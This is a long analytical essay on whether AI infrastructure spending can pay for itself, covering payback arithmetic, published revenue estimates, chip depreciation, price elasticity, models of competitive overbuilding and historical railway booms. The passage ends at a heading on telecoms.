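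Productivity may even fall while companies reorganise. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, describes this pattern. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a day. Their employer buys AI and assigns five of them to redesign the work, while the other 95 each produce 2% more. Output falls to about 97 units, so measured productivity drops by 3%. The five have developed a better way of working, but the statistics don't count its value. When they return to their old jobs and the new system lets all 100 workers produce 110 units, measured productivity rises by 13%.

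Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, expects AI to follow such a curve, according to The Straits Times' *AI is boosting UK productivity and harming jobs, says Bank of England*. McKinsey's survey offers some support. Nearly three-quarters of the 92 respondents with the largest gains said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. But 92 is a small sample, and well-run companies may be better both at redesigning work and at making money from AI.

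The other reading is that AI helps a great deal with a few tasks and only slightly with most jobs. In Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), frequent users report spending less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how much they collaborate or the mental effort they need. If writing takes up a fifth of someone's week and AI halves that time, the job takes only 10% less time. Reorganising the company won't raise that saving much unless AI can also take over other parts of the job.

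So far the evidence fits narrow gains better. The clearest benefits are in software, and companies in other industries report little benefit. Larger gains could still come later, because most of the three years these surveys cover came before capable coding agents existed, and agents for other kinds of office work are newer still. But if those gains take as long to arrive as electricity's did, they will come far too late for the AI companies. Half of Anthropic's compute commitments, for example, fall due by the end of 2030.

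The Census Bureau could help distinguish the two readings by linking firms' answers about AI to their later revenue and payroll. If gains arrive late, firms that adopted AI in 2023 should pull further ahead of similar firms each year. Cebr, for example, assumes the full effect takes four years, which would make it visible among the earliest adopters in 2027. If gains are narrow, the early adopters' lead should level off after a year or two.

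A second experiment could give some departments AI tools and others the same tools plus the time and authority to reorganise. If a lack of reorganisation has held back gains, only the second group should make large ones.

Employers' spending on AI would give an early signal of whether it is becoming as useful to accountants and lawyers as it is to programmers. If it is, employers should start paying hundreds of dollars a month for AI tools for each accountant or lawyer, well before any gain appears in national statistics.

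## How much revenue would repay the investment?

The revenue needed from employers and consumers depends on what the chips and data centres cost, how long they last and what return investors expect. A standard formula combines these into the amount an asset must earn each year.

### The payback formula

An asset that costs K and lasts n years must earn K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) each year, after running costs, to give investors a yearly return of r. Banks use the same formula to set repayments on a fixed-rate mortgage.

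To earn a 10% return on $100 billion of chips that last five years, investors need $26.4 billion a year. In the first year, $10 billion of this is their return and $16.4 billion repays part of the cost. That leaves $83.6 billion to recover, so the second year's return falls to $8.4 billion and more of the payment goes towards the cost. The fifth payment clears the rest. If the chips last only three years, investors need $40.2 billion a year. Raising the required return to 12% makes less difference, adding $1.4 billion a year to the five-year figure.

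Customers have to spend much more than this, because chips are only part of the cost. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates of construction costs imply that $100 billion of equipment needs $46 billion of buildings and power infrastructure. The buildings and infrastructure must earn $5.5 billion a year if they last 20 years. A site of that size would draw about 3.6 gigawatts. If electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour, or $2.5 billion a year, and staff, repairs and insurance cost another $3.5 billion, the owner must charge about $38 billion a year for the computing.

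A lab that rents the computing also has other expenses, including payments to researchers and resellers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55 cents on computing per dollar of revenue. At that ratio, $38 billion of computing requires $69 billion of lab revenue. If software companies buy half of the labs' output and charge their own customers twice what they paid, sales to final customers must reach about $103 billion a year, slightly more than the chips cost.

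### What one year of spending requires

The hyperscalers' capex for 2026 is about $777 billion. Suppose $600 billion of that is for AI, with $400 billion spent on computing equipment that lasts five years and $200 billion on buildings and power infrastructure that last 20. At a 10% return, the equipment must earn $105.5 billion a year and the buildings and power infrastructure $23.5 billion. Running costs, in the same proportion as before, add $24 billion, for a total of $153 billion a year.

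The table gives the final sales needed each year to cover this. In the first column of results, customers buy directly from labs with Anthropic's cost structure. In the second, resellers and software companies keep more of the money, and only 30 cents of each dollar reaches the owners of the data centres.

| Life of computing equipment | 55 cents of each dollar reaches owners | 30 cents reaches owners |
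|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $379bn a year | $694bn a year |
| 5 years | $278bn a year | $510bn a year |
| 6 years | $253bn a year | $464bn a year |

Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualised revenue of about $130 billion, less than half of the middle figure in the first column. Companies also earn money from these chips in other ways. Meta uses its chips partly to choose advertisements, and the cloud companies rent theirs to thousands of other businesses.

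The required revenue also grows as investment continues. Even if the companies spent the same amount every year, five years' worth of equipment would eventually be in use at once, and final sales would have to reach about $1.4 trillion a year. Analysts expect spending to rise well above its 2026 level, which is why most published estimates are several trillion dollars.

### Comparing the published estimates

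David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, made an influential early estimate in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). He took Nvidia's expected sales of about $150 billion a year and doubled them to cover buildings, energy and other costs. He doubled the result again so that the companies renting the chips could earn a 50% gross margin. One year's purchases would therefore have to bring in $600 billion over their lifetime. If purchases stayed level, that would also be the revenue needed each year.

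Nvidia's data-centre sales now run at about $430 billion a year, so Cahn's method now puts the revenue needed to repay the investment at $1.7 trillion. The labs' revenue has grown much faster than this requirement. OpenAI ended 2024 with annualised revenue of about $6 billion, or 1% of Cahn's original figure, while OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn about 8% of the updated one. But the gap between the labs' revenue and the required amount has more than doubled in dollars.

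The $3.5 trillion figure often quoted in newspapers comes from Van Nieuwerburgh. The Week describes it as the annual revenue AI firms would need by 2032, equal to 9% of US GDP. According to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026), it is the annual revenue that data centres built in the United States by 2032 will need once they are fully operating, which could be somewhat after 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes a 10% return, equipment that lasts six years, and a 50% margin, which leaves half of revenue to pay for chips and buildings. The requirement rises to $5.38 trillion if the margin is one-third, or to $5.7 trillion if the equipment lasts three years.

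In the worked example above, about 46 cents of each dollar that customers pay a lab is left for chips and buildings. A margin of 50% is therefore reasonable for direct sales, but too high where software companies take a large share.

CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* reports a projection Van Nieuwerburgh made in September, when the estimate was about $3.7 trillion. He calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, then roughly $100 billion, would have to grow about 80% a year to reach that figure by 2032. Their combined revenue is now $130 billion, and it would have to grow about 73% a year to reach $3.55 trillion by the end of 2032. Both companies grew faster than that in 2026, but they would have to average about 73% for six years. The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty because it leaves out the AI revenue of Google,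 Microsoft and others.

The consultancy Bain gives a higher figure for the whole world, $6 trillion a year by 2031. The National's *Just how big is $6 trillion?* (2026) explains that Bain expects $1.5 trillion of annual spending on AI infrastructure and assumes that capex will be a quarter of revenue, as it has been for cloud providers. Bain's calculation doesn't use a chip lifetime or a required return. Under the worked example's assumptions, steady spending of $1.5 trillion a year would need about $3.5 trillion of final sales, so Bain's ratio leaves far more for profit and other costs.

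A year earlier, Bain had estimated that $2 trillion in revenue would be needed by 2030, according to Quartz's *The AI boom will require $7 trillion in global investment, Brookfield says*. At the same ratio of capex to revenue, that implies only $500 billion of capex a year, so most of the increase in Bain's estimate probably reflects larger construction plans.

Gartner, a technology research firm, estimates that data-centre owners would need a total of $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion in AI revenue attributable to data centres, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion. UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion gap in AI investment returns by 2030* reports that capital spending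 from 2025 to 2030 accounts for $7.5 trillion of the $8.5 trillion.

Gartner's wording implies that equipment bought in 2030 would have to pay for itself by the end of that year, even though it will run for years afterwards. The payback formula gives a fairer target. Suppose capex is $0.5 trillion in 2025 and $1 trillion in 2026, then rises to $1.8 trillion in 2030, consistent with Gartner's total. If each year's purchases start earning their yearly payments the following year, owners need about $4 trillion by the end of 2030 to cover those payments and running costs. If the whole $3.6 trillion reached them, they would be only slightly short. But Gartner expects companies that own significant infrastructure to earn less than half of AI revenue, which would leave them more than $2 trillion short.

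| Estimate | Revenue required | Yearly or cumulative | Area | Most important assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2024 | $600bn | Yearly, if purchases stay level | World | Final sales are four times Nvidia's sales |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October 2026 | $3.55tn | Yearly, once sites are fully operating | United States | 50% margin and six-year equipment |
| Bain, September 2026 | $6tn | Yearly by 2031 | World | Capex is a quarter of revenue |
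| Gartner, October 2026 | $8.5tn | Cumulative to the end of 2030 | World | Owners recover nearly all spending by 2030 |

Forecasts of revenue have risen along with forecasts of spending. In November 2025, SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* projected nearly $4 trillion of capex by 2030 and just under $2 trillion of AI revenue, with annual revenue catching up in 2032. Gartner's figures for both are almost twice as large, with revenue still about half of capex.

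### Where could trillions of dollars come from?

*Does the Current AI Buildout Depend on an Automation Agenda?* (Kshirsagar, 2026) considers two ways to pay for the data centres. AI companies can take a share of the economic growth that AI produces, or they can charge employers for work that people are now paid to do.

Kshirsagar uses three scenarios from Anthropic for the American economy in 2030. AI adds 1.6% to GDP ($540 billion) in the modest scenario, 8.3% ($2.8 trillion) in the middle one, and 32.4% ($10.9 trillion) in the extreme one. Even if customers in the middle scenario spent the entire gain on AI, they would not cover Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.55 trillion. In the extreme scenario, a third of the gain would be enough. Executives so far report an average productivity gain of about 0.3% over three years, well below even the modest scenario.

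The second route draws on a larger pool of money. American employers spend roughly $16 trillion a year on labour, and $3.55 trillion is 22% of that. AI companies would not need to replace 22% of workers to earn this much, because American data centres also serve foreign customers and some AI revenue will come from existing software and advertising budgets. Still, it is hard to see how they could reach that figure by 2032 with tools that only save office workers a few hours a week.

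Bain reaches a similar conclusion. It expects $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion a year in revenue from making businesses more productive and $200-400 billion from consumers, according to TechRadar's *Generate $6 trillion in annual revenue or face a major collapse*. The remaining $4.2 trillion would have to come from new products, many of which barely exist today, in areas such as search, autonomous machines and robotics.

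Optimists think such products will arrive. Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis told Kantrowitz, in *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?*, that people lack the creativity to imagine returns beyond coding subscriptions and per-token charges. SemiAnalysis expects AI to earn money in fields such as chip design and drug discovery. A lab that discovered a successful drug could earn far more from it than from selling the tokens used to find it. But drug trials take years, and chips bought in 2026 may have to repay their cost by 2031.

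### How long do chips stay useful?

A chip's accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads the cost. Its economic life ends when it can no longer earn more than it costs to run. Hyperscalers use accounting lives of five to six years for their servers, which Kshirsagar considers questionable.

*Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), calls the life of AI chips the most influential assumption in estimates of how much the industry must invest. In its example, the owner of a $50,000 chip spreads the cost over five years, at $10,000 a year. If better chips make it uneconomic after three years, the owner must write off the remaining $20,000.

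A long accounting life can therefore make current profits look too high. Spreading the cost of $400 billion of equipment over six years gives a yearly expense of $67 billion, compared with $133 billion over three years. Anomaly Investments, in *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, estimates that the industry will understate this expense by a total of $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Changing the accounts would change what investors think the companies' shares are worth, even though the cash already spent would stay the same.

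The main reason to expect chips to have short lives is that Nvidia now releases a faster generation every year. If a new chip does four times as much work as an old one and rents for $4 an hour, customers will pay at most about $1 an hour for the old one. Its owner will keep it running as long as $1 covers the electricity and upkeep. But if the site has no spare power, the owner may replace the old chip early, because a new one in its place could earn four times as much.

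Rental prices so far point to longer lives. Lee and Greenbaum find that older Nvidia chips, the A100 and H100, still rent for enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. Companies can move them from training to less demanding work, such as answering simple questions or generating training data. But Lee and Greenbaum acknowledge that these rents may reflect the current shortage, and Van Nieuwerburgh warns that prices during a shortage are a poor guide to prices once the data centres now being built open.

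A chip can run for its full accounting life and still lose money for its owner if its earnings fall too quickly. If earnings on $100 billion of five-year chips fall by 25% a year, the chips must earn $41 billion in the first year to give a 10% return, and will earn only $13 billion in the fifth. That first-year figure is slightly higher than the chips would need if they earned a steady amount and lasted only three years.

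RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* forecasts that chip prices will hold until supply catches up with demand around 2028, after which prices for older generations will fall towards the cash cost of running them. Chips bought at the end of 2026 would then have about two years before their prices fell, and $100 billion of them would have to earn $58 billion a year to repay their cost in that time. An owner with a five-year fixed-price contract passes this risk to the customer. Anthropic, for example, would have to keep paying for the TPUs it has leased even if newer chips were much cheaper.

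Neoclouds without such contracts are in the weakest position. Bloomberg Opinion's *Blackstone’s AI Data Center Deals Are Looking Shaky* points out that they owe fixed debt payments while the value of their chips can change. Gartner predicts that over 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. It expects customers to spend only $66 billion on rented AI computing in 2027 and $174 billion in 2030, too little for most providers to recover their investment before the current chips need replacing. That spending forecast looks low because Anthropic alone has compute bills of $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, though Gartner may not count all of Anthropic's contracts as rented computing.

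### Do cheap models destroy the profits?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best at a much lower price. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, caused a second market shock in July 2026.

The case against the labs is that anyone can download an open model and sell access to it without paying to train it. Competition between these sellers pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. The Week adds that most customers don't need the most sophisticated models. The labs would then have to lower their prices and would struggle to pay for training.

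According to Anthropic's accounts, the company had 66 cents of each dollar of revenue left for research and other costs in the first half of 2026, after paying for serving customers, partners and marketing. If competition forced it to cut its prices by 70%, usage that now brings in a dollar would bring in 30 cents. Serving customers would still cost 15 cents, and partners and marketing would take about 6 cents if they kept the same share of revenue, leaving only 9 cents. Usage would have to grow about sevenfold to provide as much money for research as before.

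The usual reply is the Jevons argument, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many more uses for cheaper power. S&P Global's *AI won’t solve its own energy problem* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI. Google reduced the energy needed for a Gemini text prompt 33-fold in a year, but efficiency has led to more consumption. RenewEconomy estimates that demand for tokens is growing six- to tenfold a year.

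Which side is right depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. At an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles use and total spending stays the same. At 0.5, use rises by 41% and spending falls by 29%. At 1.5, use rises to 2.8 times its previous level and spending rises by 41%.

The effect on chip owners also depends on why the price fell. If a new method halves both the price and the computing needed for each answer, demand for chips rises only when elasticity is above 1. If labs halve their prices by accepting lower margins, each answer needs as much computing as before, so any increase in use raises demand for chips to run the models. But lower margins might force labs to cut back on training, and training and research use a large part of Anthropic's compute.

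If labs' costs don't fall, they need a higher elasticity than chip owners do. With Anthropic's costs, a small price cut increases the money left for research only if elasticity is above about 1.2. The 70% cut in the example requires an elasticity of about 1.6. Even that may not be enough for an individual lab, because customers may use much more AI but buy it from a competitor.

The fear that DeepSeek would reduce demand for chips has been wrong so far, since growth in hyperscalers' capex has accelerated. Lee and Greenbaum also think demand is currently closer to elastic, so cheaper computing leads to more use instead of lower spending. They warn that this could change if additional compute starts to bring less benefit.

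Rapid growth in tokens doesn't prove that demand is elastic, however, because models became much more capable while their prices fell. Many companies that now use coding agents would not have bought the models of 2024 at any price. A better test would be a price cut on an existing model. If a lab halved the price and use more than doubled over the next few months, relative to use of a similar model whose price had not changed, elasticity would be above 1. Labs have the data to run this test, and investors would learn more from the results than from the total number of tokens that labs process.

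## Why might companies build more than the returns justify?

A company that doubts a data centre will pay for itself may still build it, because a rival that builds first could take its customers. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) models this rivalry in *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper, and argues that it leads companies to build too much. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, instead assume that companies invest only what they expect to earn back, and use the industry's spending to calculate how productive companies must believe AI has become.

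### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms compete for a market that will bring the winner $100 billion. The loser gets nothing, and neither firm can recover what it spends. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If firm A spends x and firm B spends y, A's expected profit in billions of dollars is

100 × x / (x + y) − x

A should keep spending until an extra dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when 100 × y / (x + y)² = 1. B is identical and faces the same choice, so both spend the same amount. Setting y equal to x gives 100 / 4x = 1, so each spends $25 billion. Together they spend $50 billion, half the value of the prize, and each has an even chance of winning the $100 billion, for an expected profit of $25 billion.

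Both would be better off if each spent $10 billion. The odds would still be even, and each would expect to make $40 billion. But if B spent $10 billion, A could spend $20 billion and raise its chance of winning to two-thirds. A's expected profit would rise by $6.7 billion, while B's would fall by $16.7 billion. A has no reason to care about B's loss, and B has the same incentive to spend more.

Total spending rises with the number of competitors. Five firms competing for a single $100 billion prize would spend $16 billion each, or $80 billion in total, and each would expect a profit of only $4 billion. Total spending falls if the same sum is split among more winners. With two equal prizes of $50 billion, awarded one after the other, the five firms spend $67.5 billion in total. With three equal prizes they spend $52 billion, and with four, $32 billion. With five, every firm is sure of a prize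 and has no reason to spend anything.

Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, calls the AI companies' position a strategic trap, in which heavy investment is the best choice for any large firm whatever the others do (a "dominant" choice). In the simple contest, however, a company's best choice depends on what its rival spends. If B spent $64 billion, A's best reply would be only $16 billion, and if B spent $100 billion, A should spend nothing. A rich company could therefore discourage its rivals by committing to a very large sum first.

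### The BIS model

In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, firms compete over time for a few dominant positions, and the winners take most of the revenue. Unlike in the simple contest, their spending has some value to society because it advances the technology. The model therefore compares investment with an efficient level, beyond which another dollar costs society more than it brings in. Firms invest more than that because some of what they gain from the last dollar is revenue their rivals lose.

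In *The AI investment race*, Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's numbers using company accounts and disclosed deals, and finds that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, which the paper describes as a conservative baseline. The ratio rises to about three when demand is less elastic. A plausible reason is that extra computing then soon runs out of valuable uses, which lowers the efficient level, while the reward for beating a rival remains.

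If the 1.5 ratio applied to the hyperscalers' $777 billion of capex in 2026, about $520 billion would be efficient and $260 billion would be excess. If the ratio were three, the excess would be about $520 billion. These amounts are only rough, since some of that capex has nothing to do with AI.

In the two-firm contest, both firms expect to make money even though they spend far more than they would if they cooperated. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the same model to estimate the industry's surplus, which is revenue minus capex and debt payments. It compares a scenario in which AI earns its full revenue with one in which productivity is half as high and some of the financing unwinds. The surplus shrinks as companies commit more money, and it can become negative in the second scenario.

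The BIS considered scenarios with total commitments of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion for 2025 to 2030. Analysts at JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs expect nearly $6 trillion by 2030, according to The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust*. If they are right, the industry will have even less room for disappointing returns than in the BIS's scenarios.

### Why debt and early commitments raise the risk

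Rungcharoenkitkul argues that a larger boom is more likely to disappoint because AI has to be more productive to pay for it. In the earlier payback example, $600 billion of AI investment needed about $278 billion of final sales a year, while $400 billion would need only $185 billion. If customers bought $230 billion of AI a year, the smaller investment would pay off and the larger one would not, even with the same technology.

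Debt makes the disappointment more damaging. If a company must repay lenders $20 billion when demand is weak, it may have to sell AI hardware to do so. Its rivals are the natural buyers, but weak demand has left them short of money too. If the hardware sells for half of what it is worth in use, the company must give up $40 billion of machines to raise $20 billion. Its sales also lower the market price of other companies' hardware. Where that hardware is security for loans, lenders may demand repayment, causing further sales.

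A cautious company could wait until demand was clear and pay with its own cash, but by then its rivals might hold the dominant positions. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, firms therefore commit early and use debt and circular financing, which makes a bust both more likely and deeper.

The BIS warns that shortages of chips and electricity may also lead companies to sign long contracts for future capacity, which leaves them more exposed if demand is lower than expected. Anthropic's binding compute commitments carry this risk.

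### How one company's failure could spread

Rungcharoenkitkul also models the industry as a network of companies with financial claims on each other. If one company fails, losses can pass from one to the next, especially when the network is concentrated.

A cloud company is safer when the money it is owed is spread across several AI labs. Suppose one lab fails while owing $20 billion to a cloud company whose assets exceed its debts by $15 billion. The loss is larger than that cushion, so the cloud company fails too, and its own lenders and suppliers then lose money. If four labs had each owed it $5 billion, the failure of one would have cost it only a third of its cushion. But having four customers would not save it if they all failed together, as they might if demand for AI collapsed.

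Among the hyperscalers, Oracle looks most like the cloud company in this example, because of its debts and its dependence on OpenAI. Microsoft also sells a lot of computing to OpenAI, but it could absorb a much larger loss. Construction and engineering contractors are also vulnerable. The BIS considers their finances comparatively fragile, and they would lose work as soon as the hyperscalers cut back.

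It is hard to say how far such losses would spread. The BIS notes that companies disclose little about the terms of many deals, and warns that some may have pledged the same asset to several lenders. Researchers who map the network from disclosed deals could therefore miss important connections.

Outside the industry, shareholders have more at stake than bondholders. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI firms made up 40% of the value of the US stock market in 2025, up from 24% in 2022. AI firms issued $243 billion of bonds in 2025, about 8% of the total for non-financial companies. BIS economists judged the risks to financial stability "moderate" in January 2026, but AI companies' borrowing has grown quickly since then.

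### What companies must believe about AI

Wachter and Wachter start from the standard rule that a company should buy machines until the last one earns just enough to cover its wear and the return investors require. If AI becomes more productive, every machine earns more, so the company buys more until the last one again earns just enough. In their model, the capital a company wants rises in proportion to productivity, so a company that wants twice as much capital must believe that productivity has doubled.

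The Wachters apply this rule to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together spent $155 billion on capex in 2022. They assume a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so that spending was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. They put the same companies' capex for 2024 to 2027 at $2.45 trillion, and find that productivity must have risen by a factor of about 2.7 to justify that spending.

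With a factor of 2.7, the companies would want about $1.67 trillion of capital. To reach that, they would spend $1.05 trillion on expansion and $155 billion on replacing equipment that wore out in the first year. Replacing worn-out equipment over the next three years would cost another $1.25 trillion, for a total of about $2.45 trillion.

This result holds whatever return investors require, as long as that return stayed the same throughout, but it relies on a forecast of $1.09 trillion for 2027, which is 44% of the total. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026's, the factor would be about 2.4. With Vanguard's more recent capex figures, it is still 2.7.

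The Wachters can't infer anything about later breakthroughs from the spending to 2027, so they assume AI has a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, since forecasts of AI progress vary widely.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | AI sector's share of output | GDP added by AI | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
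| None | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441bn |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186bn |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192bn |

In the first scenario, investment ends up at about 40% of its 2027 level even though nobody has made a mistake, because maintaining a stock of machines costs less than building it up. The boom could therefore end in a steep fall in investment even if every data centre earned the return its owner expected.

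The Wachters put the chance of another jump after 2030 at about 4% a year. They infer this from share prices, which in May 2026 implied long-run dividend growth of about 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump would produce roughly that growth. This estimate is only as reliable as the stock market's valuation of AI, and share prices have fallen sharply since then.

The method's more serious weakness is that it treats any surge in investment as a sign of higher productivity, so it would have found a large jump during the telecom boom too. The Wachters acknowledge that they measure managers' beliefs, which can be wrong. Even their lowest scenario adds about 5% to GDP. They contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% over ten years. Executives' reports of a 0.3% gain so far are closer to Acemoglu's figure.

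### Can rivalry explain the same spending?

To check whether a race between the companies could have inflated their result, the Wachters repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. Productivity would have to rise by a factor of 2.0 to justify Amazon's spending, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that the implied jump is large even for individual companies.

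This check doesn't rule out a race for market share. A company that expects to double its share needs twice as much capital even if AI has become no more productive. If Alphabet expected that, its spending would imply a productivity factor of about 1.6 instead of 3.1. Oracle's 6.1 probably reflects hopes of gaining share, since AI is unlikely to be three times as useful in Oracle's data centres as in Amazon's. (Amazon's figure is also low because its 2022 spending included many warehouses.) The companies can't all increase their share of the same market, so some of them must be wrong.

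The BIS estimate allows a rough correction for overbuilding, assuming companies were not already overbuilding in 2022. If companies want 2.7 times as much capital as in 2022, and this is 1.5 times the efficient amount, then the efficient amount is only 1.8 times the 2022 level. In the scenario without further jumps, AI would then add about 2.5% to GDP instead of 5%. If companies want three times the efficient amount, the efficient amount would be below the 2022 level, which is hard to believe given how fast AI revenue has grown.

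The Wachters' figure could also be too low. Cautious managers may invest less than they should, and companies with market power may limit capacity to keep prices high.

### What executives say about building too little

Several executives have said that they worry more about building too little than too much. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, and that Alphabet could find other uses for spare infrastructure. Mark Zuckerberg said in a September 2025 interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was a greater risk for Meta. That November, OpenAI's Sam Altman said a shortage of computing power was more likely than a surplus and would be a more serious problem for his company.

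Dario Amodei is more cautious, as his warning about bankruptcy shows. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, defends the company's $200 billion plan on more conventional grounds. Wachter and Wachter quote him as citing strong demand and predicting a "strong long-term return on invested capital".

These statements are weak evidence about returns, because the executives need investors to accept their spending. But their reasoning can be sound for each company and still lead the industry to overbuild. Suppose a company would miss out on $100 billion of profit by not building if demand is high, and would waste $30 billion by building if demand is low. It should build whenever the chance of high demand is above 23%.

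But if the company didn't build, rivals might earn $80 billion of that $100 billion. Only the other $20 billion would be a loss to the industry as a whole, so the project benefits the industry only when the chance of high demand is above 60%. When the chance is between 23% and 60%, a manager who serves shareholders well will build a data centre that the industry would be better off without. The Wachters could therefore be right about managers' motives even if the BIS is right that the industry is building too much.

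### Testing the two models

The BIS model depends on the market having few winners, which describes the labs better than the cloud companies. On Vercel, for example, most of the money goes to Anthropic, although Anthropic recently overtook OpenAI in revenue, so a leading position may not last. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have fast-growing cloud businesses. Since the cloud companies do most of the building, the BIS model may overestimate how much of the investment comes from companies competing to be one of a few winners.

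Its other main assumption, that the hardware is specialised, matters most in a general downturn. A hyperscaler whose own AI product fails can rent its chips to other AI companies or use them to choose which advertisements to show. If demand for AI fell everywhere, the buildings and power connections would keep more of their value than the chips, and the indebted neoclouds would probably be forced to sell the most.

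The Wachters' assumption that managers act in shareholders' interest is most doubtful at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. But Meta's spending implies a smaller jump in productivity than Microsoft's does, so there is no clear sign that a founder's control has led to unusual spending. The comparison is imperfect because Meta was already investing heavily in 2022.

Later profits will be a better test. Under the Wachters' assumptions, the $1.05 trillion of added capital must earn about $420 billion a year after running costs, enough to cover wear and a 15% return. If it earns much less once the data centres are in full use, managers were too optimistic or were spending to beat their rivals. Earning that much would mean managers were right about AI, but the industry could still have overbuilt, as in the two-firm contest.

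Share prices could help tell the two apart. When a company unexpectedly raises its capex, its rivals' shares should fall if investors think those rivals will lose customers to it, and rise if investors see the announcement as news that demand for AI is stronger than they thought.

A competitor's exit would distinguish the two models even better. In the simple contest, total spending falls from $80 billion to $75 billion when five firms become four, and to $50 billion when only two remain. If companies build only to meet demand, the remaining firms should take over the customers and total spending should barely change. This comparison works only if the competitor leaves for reasons of its own, such as too much debt, because weak demand for AI would reduce spending in both models.

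## How did earlier technology booms and AI booms end?

It will take years for profits to show whether AI companies have built too much, but the results of earlier booms are already known. The usual comparisons are with British railways in the 1840s, American railways before 1873 and telecoms in the late 1990s. AI research has also lost much of its funding twice.

### British railways in the 1840s

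Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. Good harvests and low interest rates then made investors keen to fund more. Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so its records show how quickly the companies' plans grew. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, reports that Parliament approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846.

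British railway share prices peaked in July 1845, after rising for about two and a half years, and fell 64% by October 1849. Construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it reached about £44 million, almost as much as the national government's budget. Spending in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845. Investors had lost their enthusiasm, but they chose to finish half-built lines and earn a little rather than abandon them and get nothing.

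The lines cost about 50% more to build than planned, and revenue was 30-40% below forecasts. Running costs took half of revenue instead of the expected 40%. Suppose a company planned to spend £100 on a line and earn £7 a year after running costs, the typical official forecast. It needed £11.70 of revenue, of which it expected to keep 60%. If revenue was 35% lower, it took in £7.60 and kept half of that, £3.80. The line had cost £150, so the return was about 2.5%.

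Demand for rail travel never collapsed. Campbell's *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012) finds that receipts at the ten largest railways rose 44% between 1847 and 1850. But their mileage rose 110%, so receipts per mile fell by almost a third.

Ordinary shareholders lost the most. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned railway shares that originally cost £50, rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849. Most holders of the railways' bonds and preference shares did well, because the companies had to pay them first. By 1852 Britain had around 7,000 miles of railway, and the network kept growing until the 1920s.

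### American railways and the panic of 1873

The American railway network grew from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to about 70,000 in 1872. Ahamed (2026) writes in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* that bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the construction. A British railway with too little traffic could cut its dividend, but an American one still owed interest and could go bankrupt.

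By the autumn of 1872 barely 100 of the 350 railway companies were paying dividends. Many had built duplicate lines or crossed thinly populated country. War between France and Prussia had made European investors, an important source of money, less willing to lend. Jay Cooke, the country's best-known banker, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific railway but had raised only $14 million by early 1873. He kept construction going with his own bank's money, including deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. On September 18, New York's largest banks refused to lend him more, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days.

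Construction had begun to slow well before then. FRED's *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States* shows that companies added 7,379 miles in 1871, 5,870 in 1872 and only 1,711 in 1875, a fall of 77% from the peak. Virginia Tech's history of the depression, which lasted until 1879, treats the bank's failure as both a symptom of the railways' problems and a cause of the crisis.

Bondholders suffered most of the direct losses. Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, find that companies defaulted on 36% of all American corporate bonds, by face value, between 1873 and 1875, compared with 13% in the worst three years of the Great Depression. But the tracks remained, and companies added a record 9,846 miles in 1881. That boom also ended in a bust, as did another in 1893.

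### Telecoms and the dotcom boom

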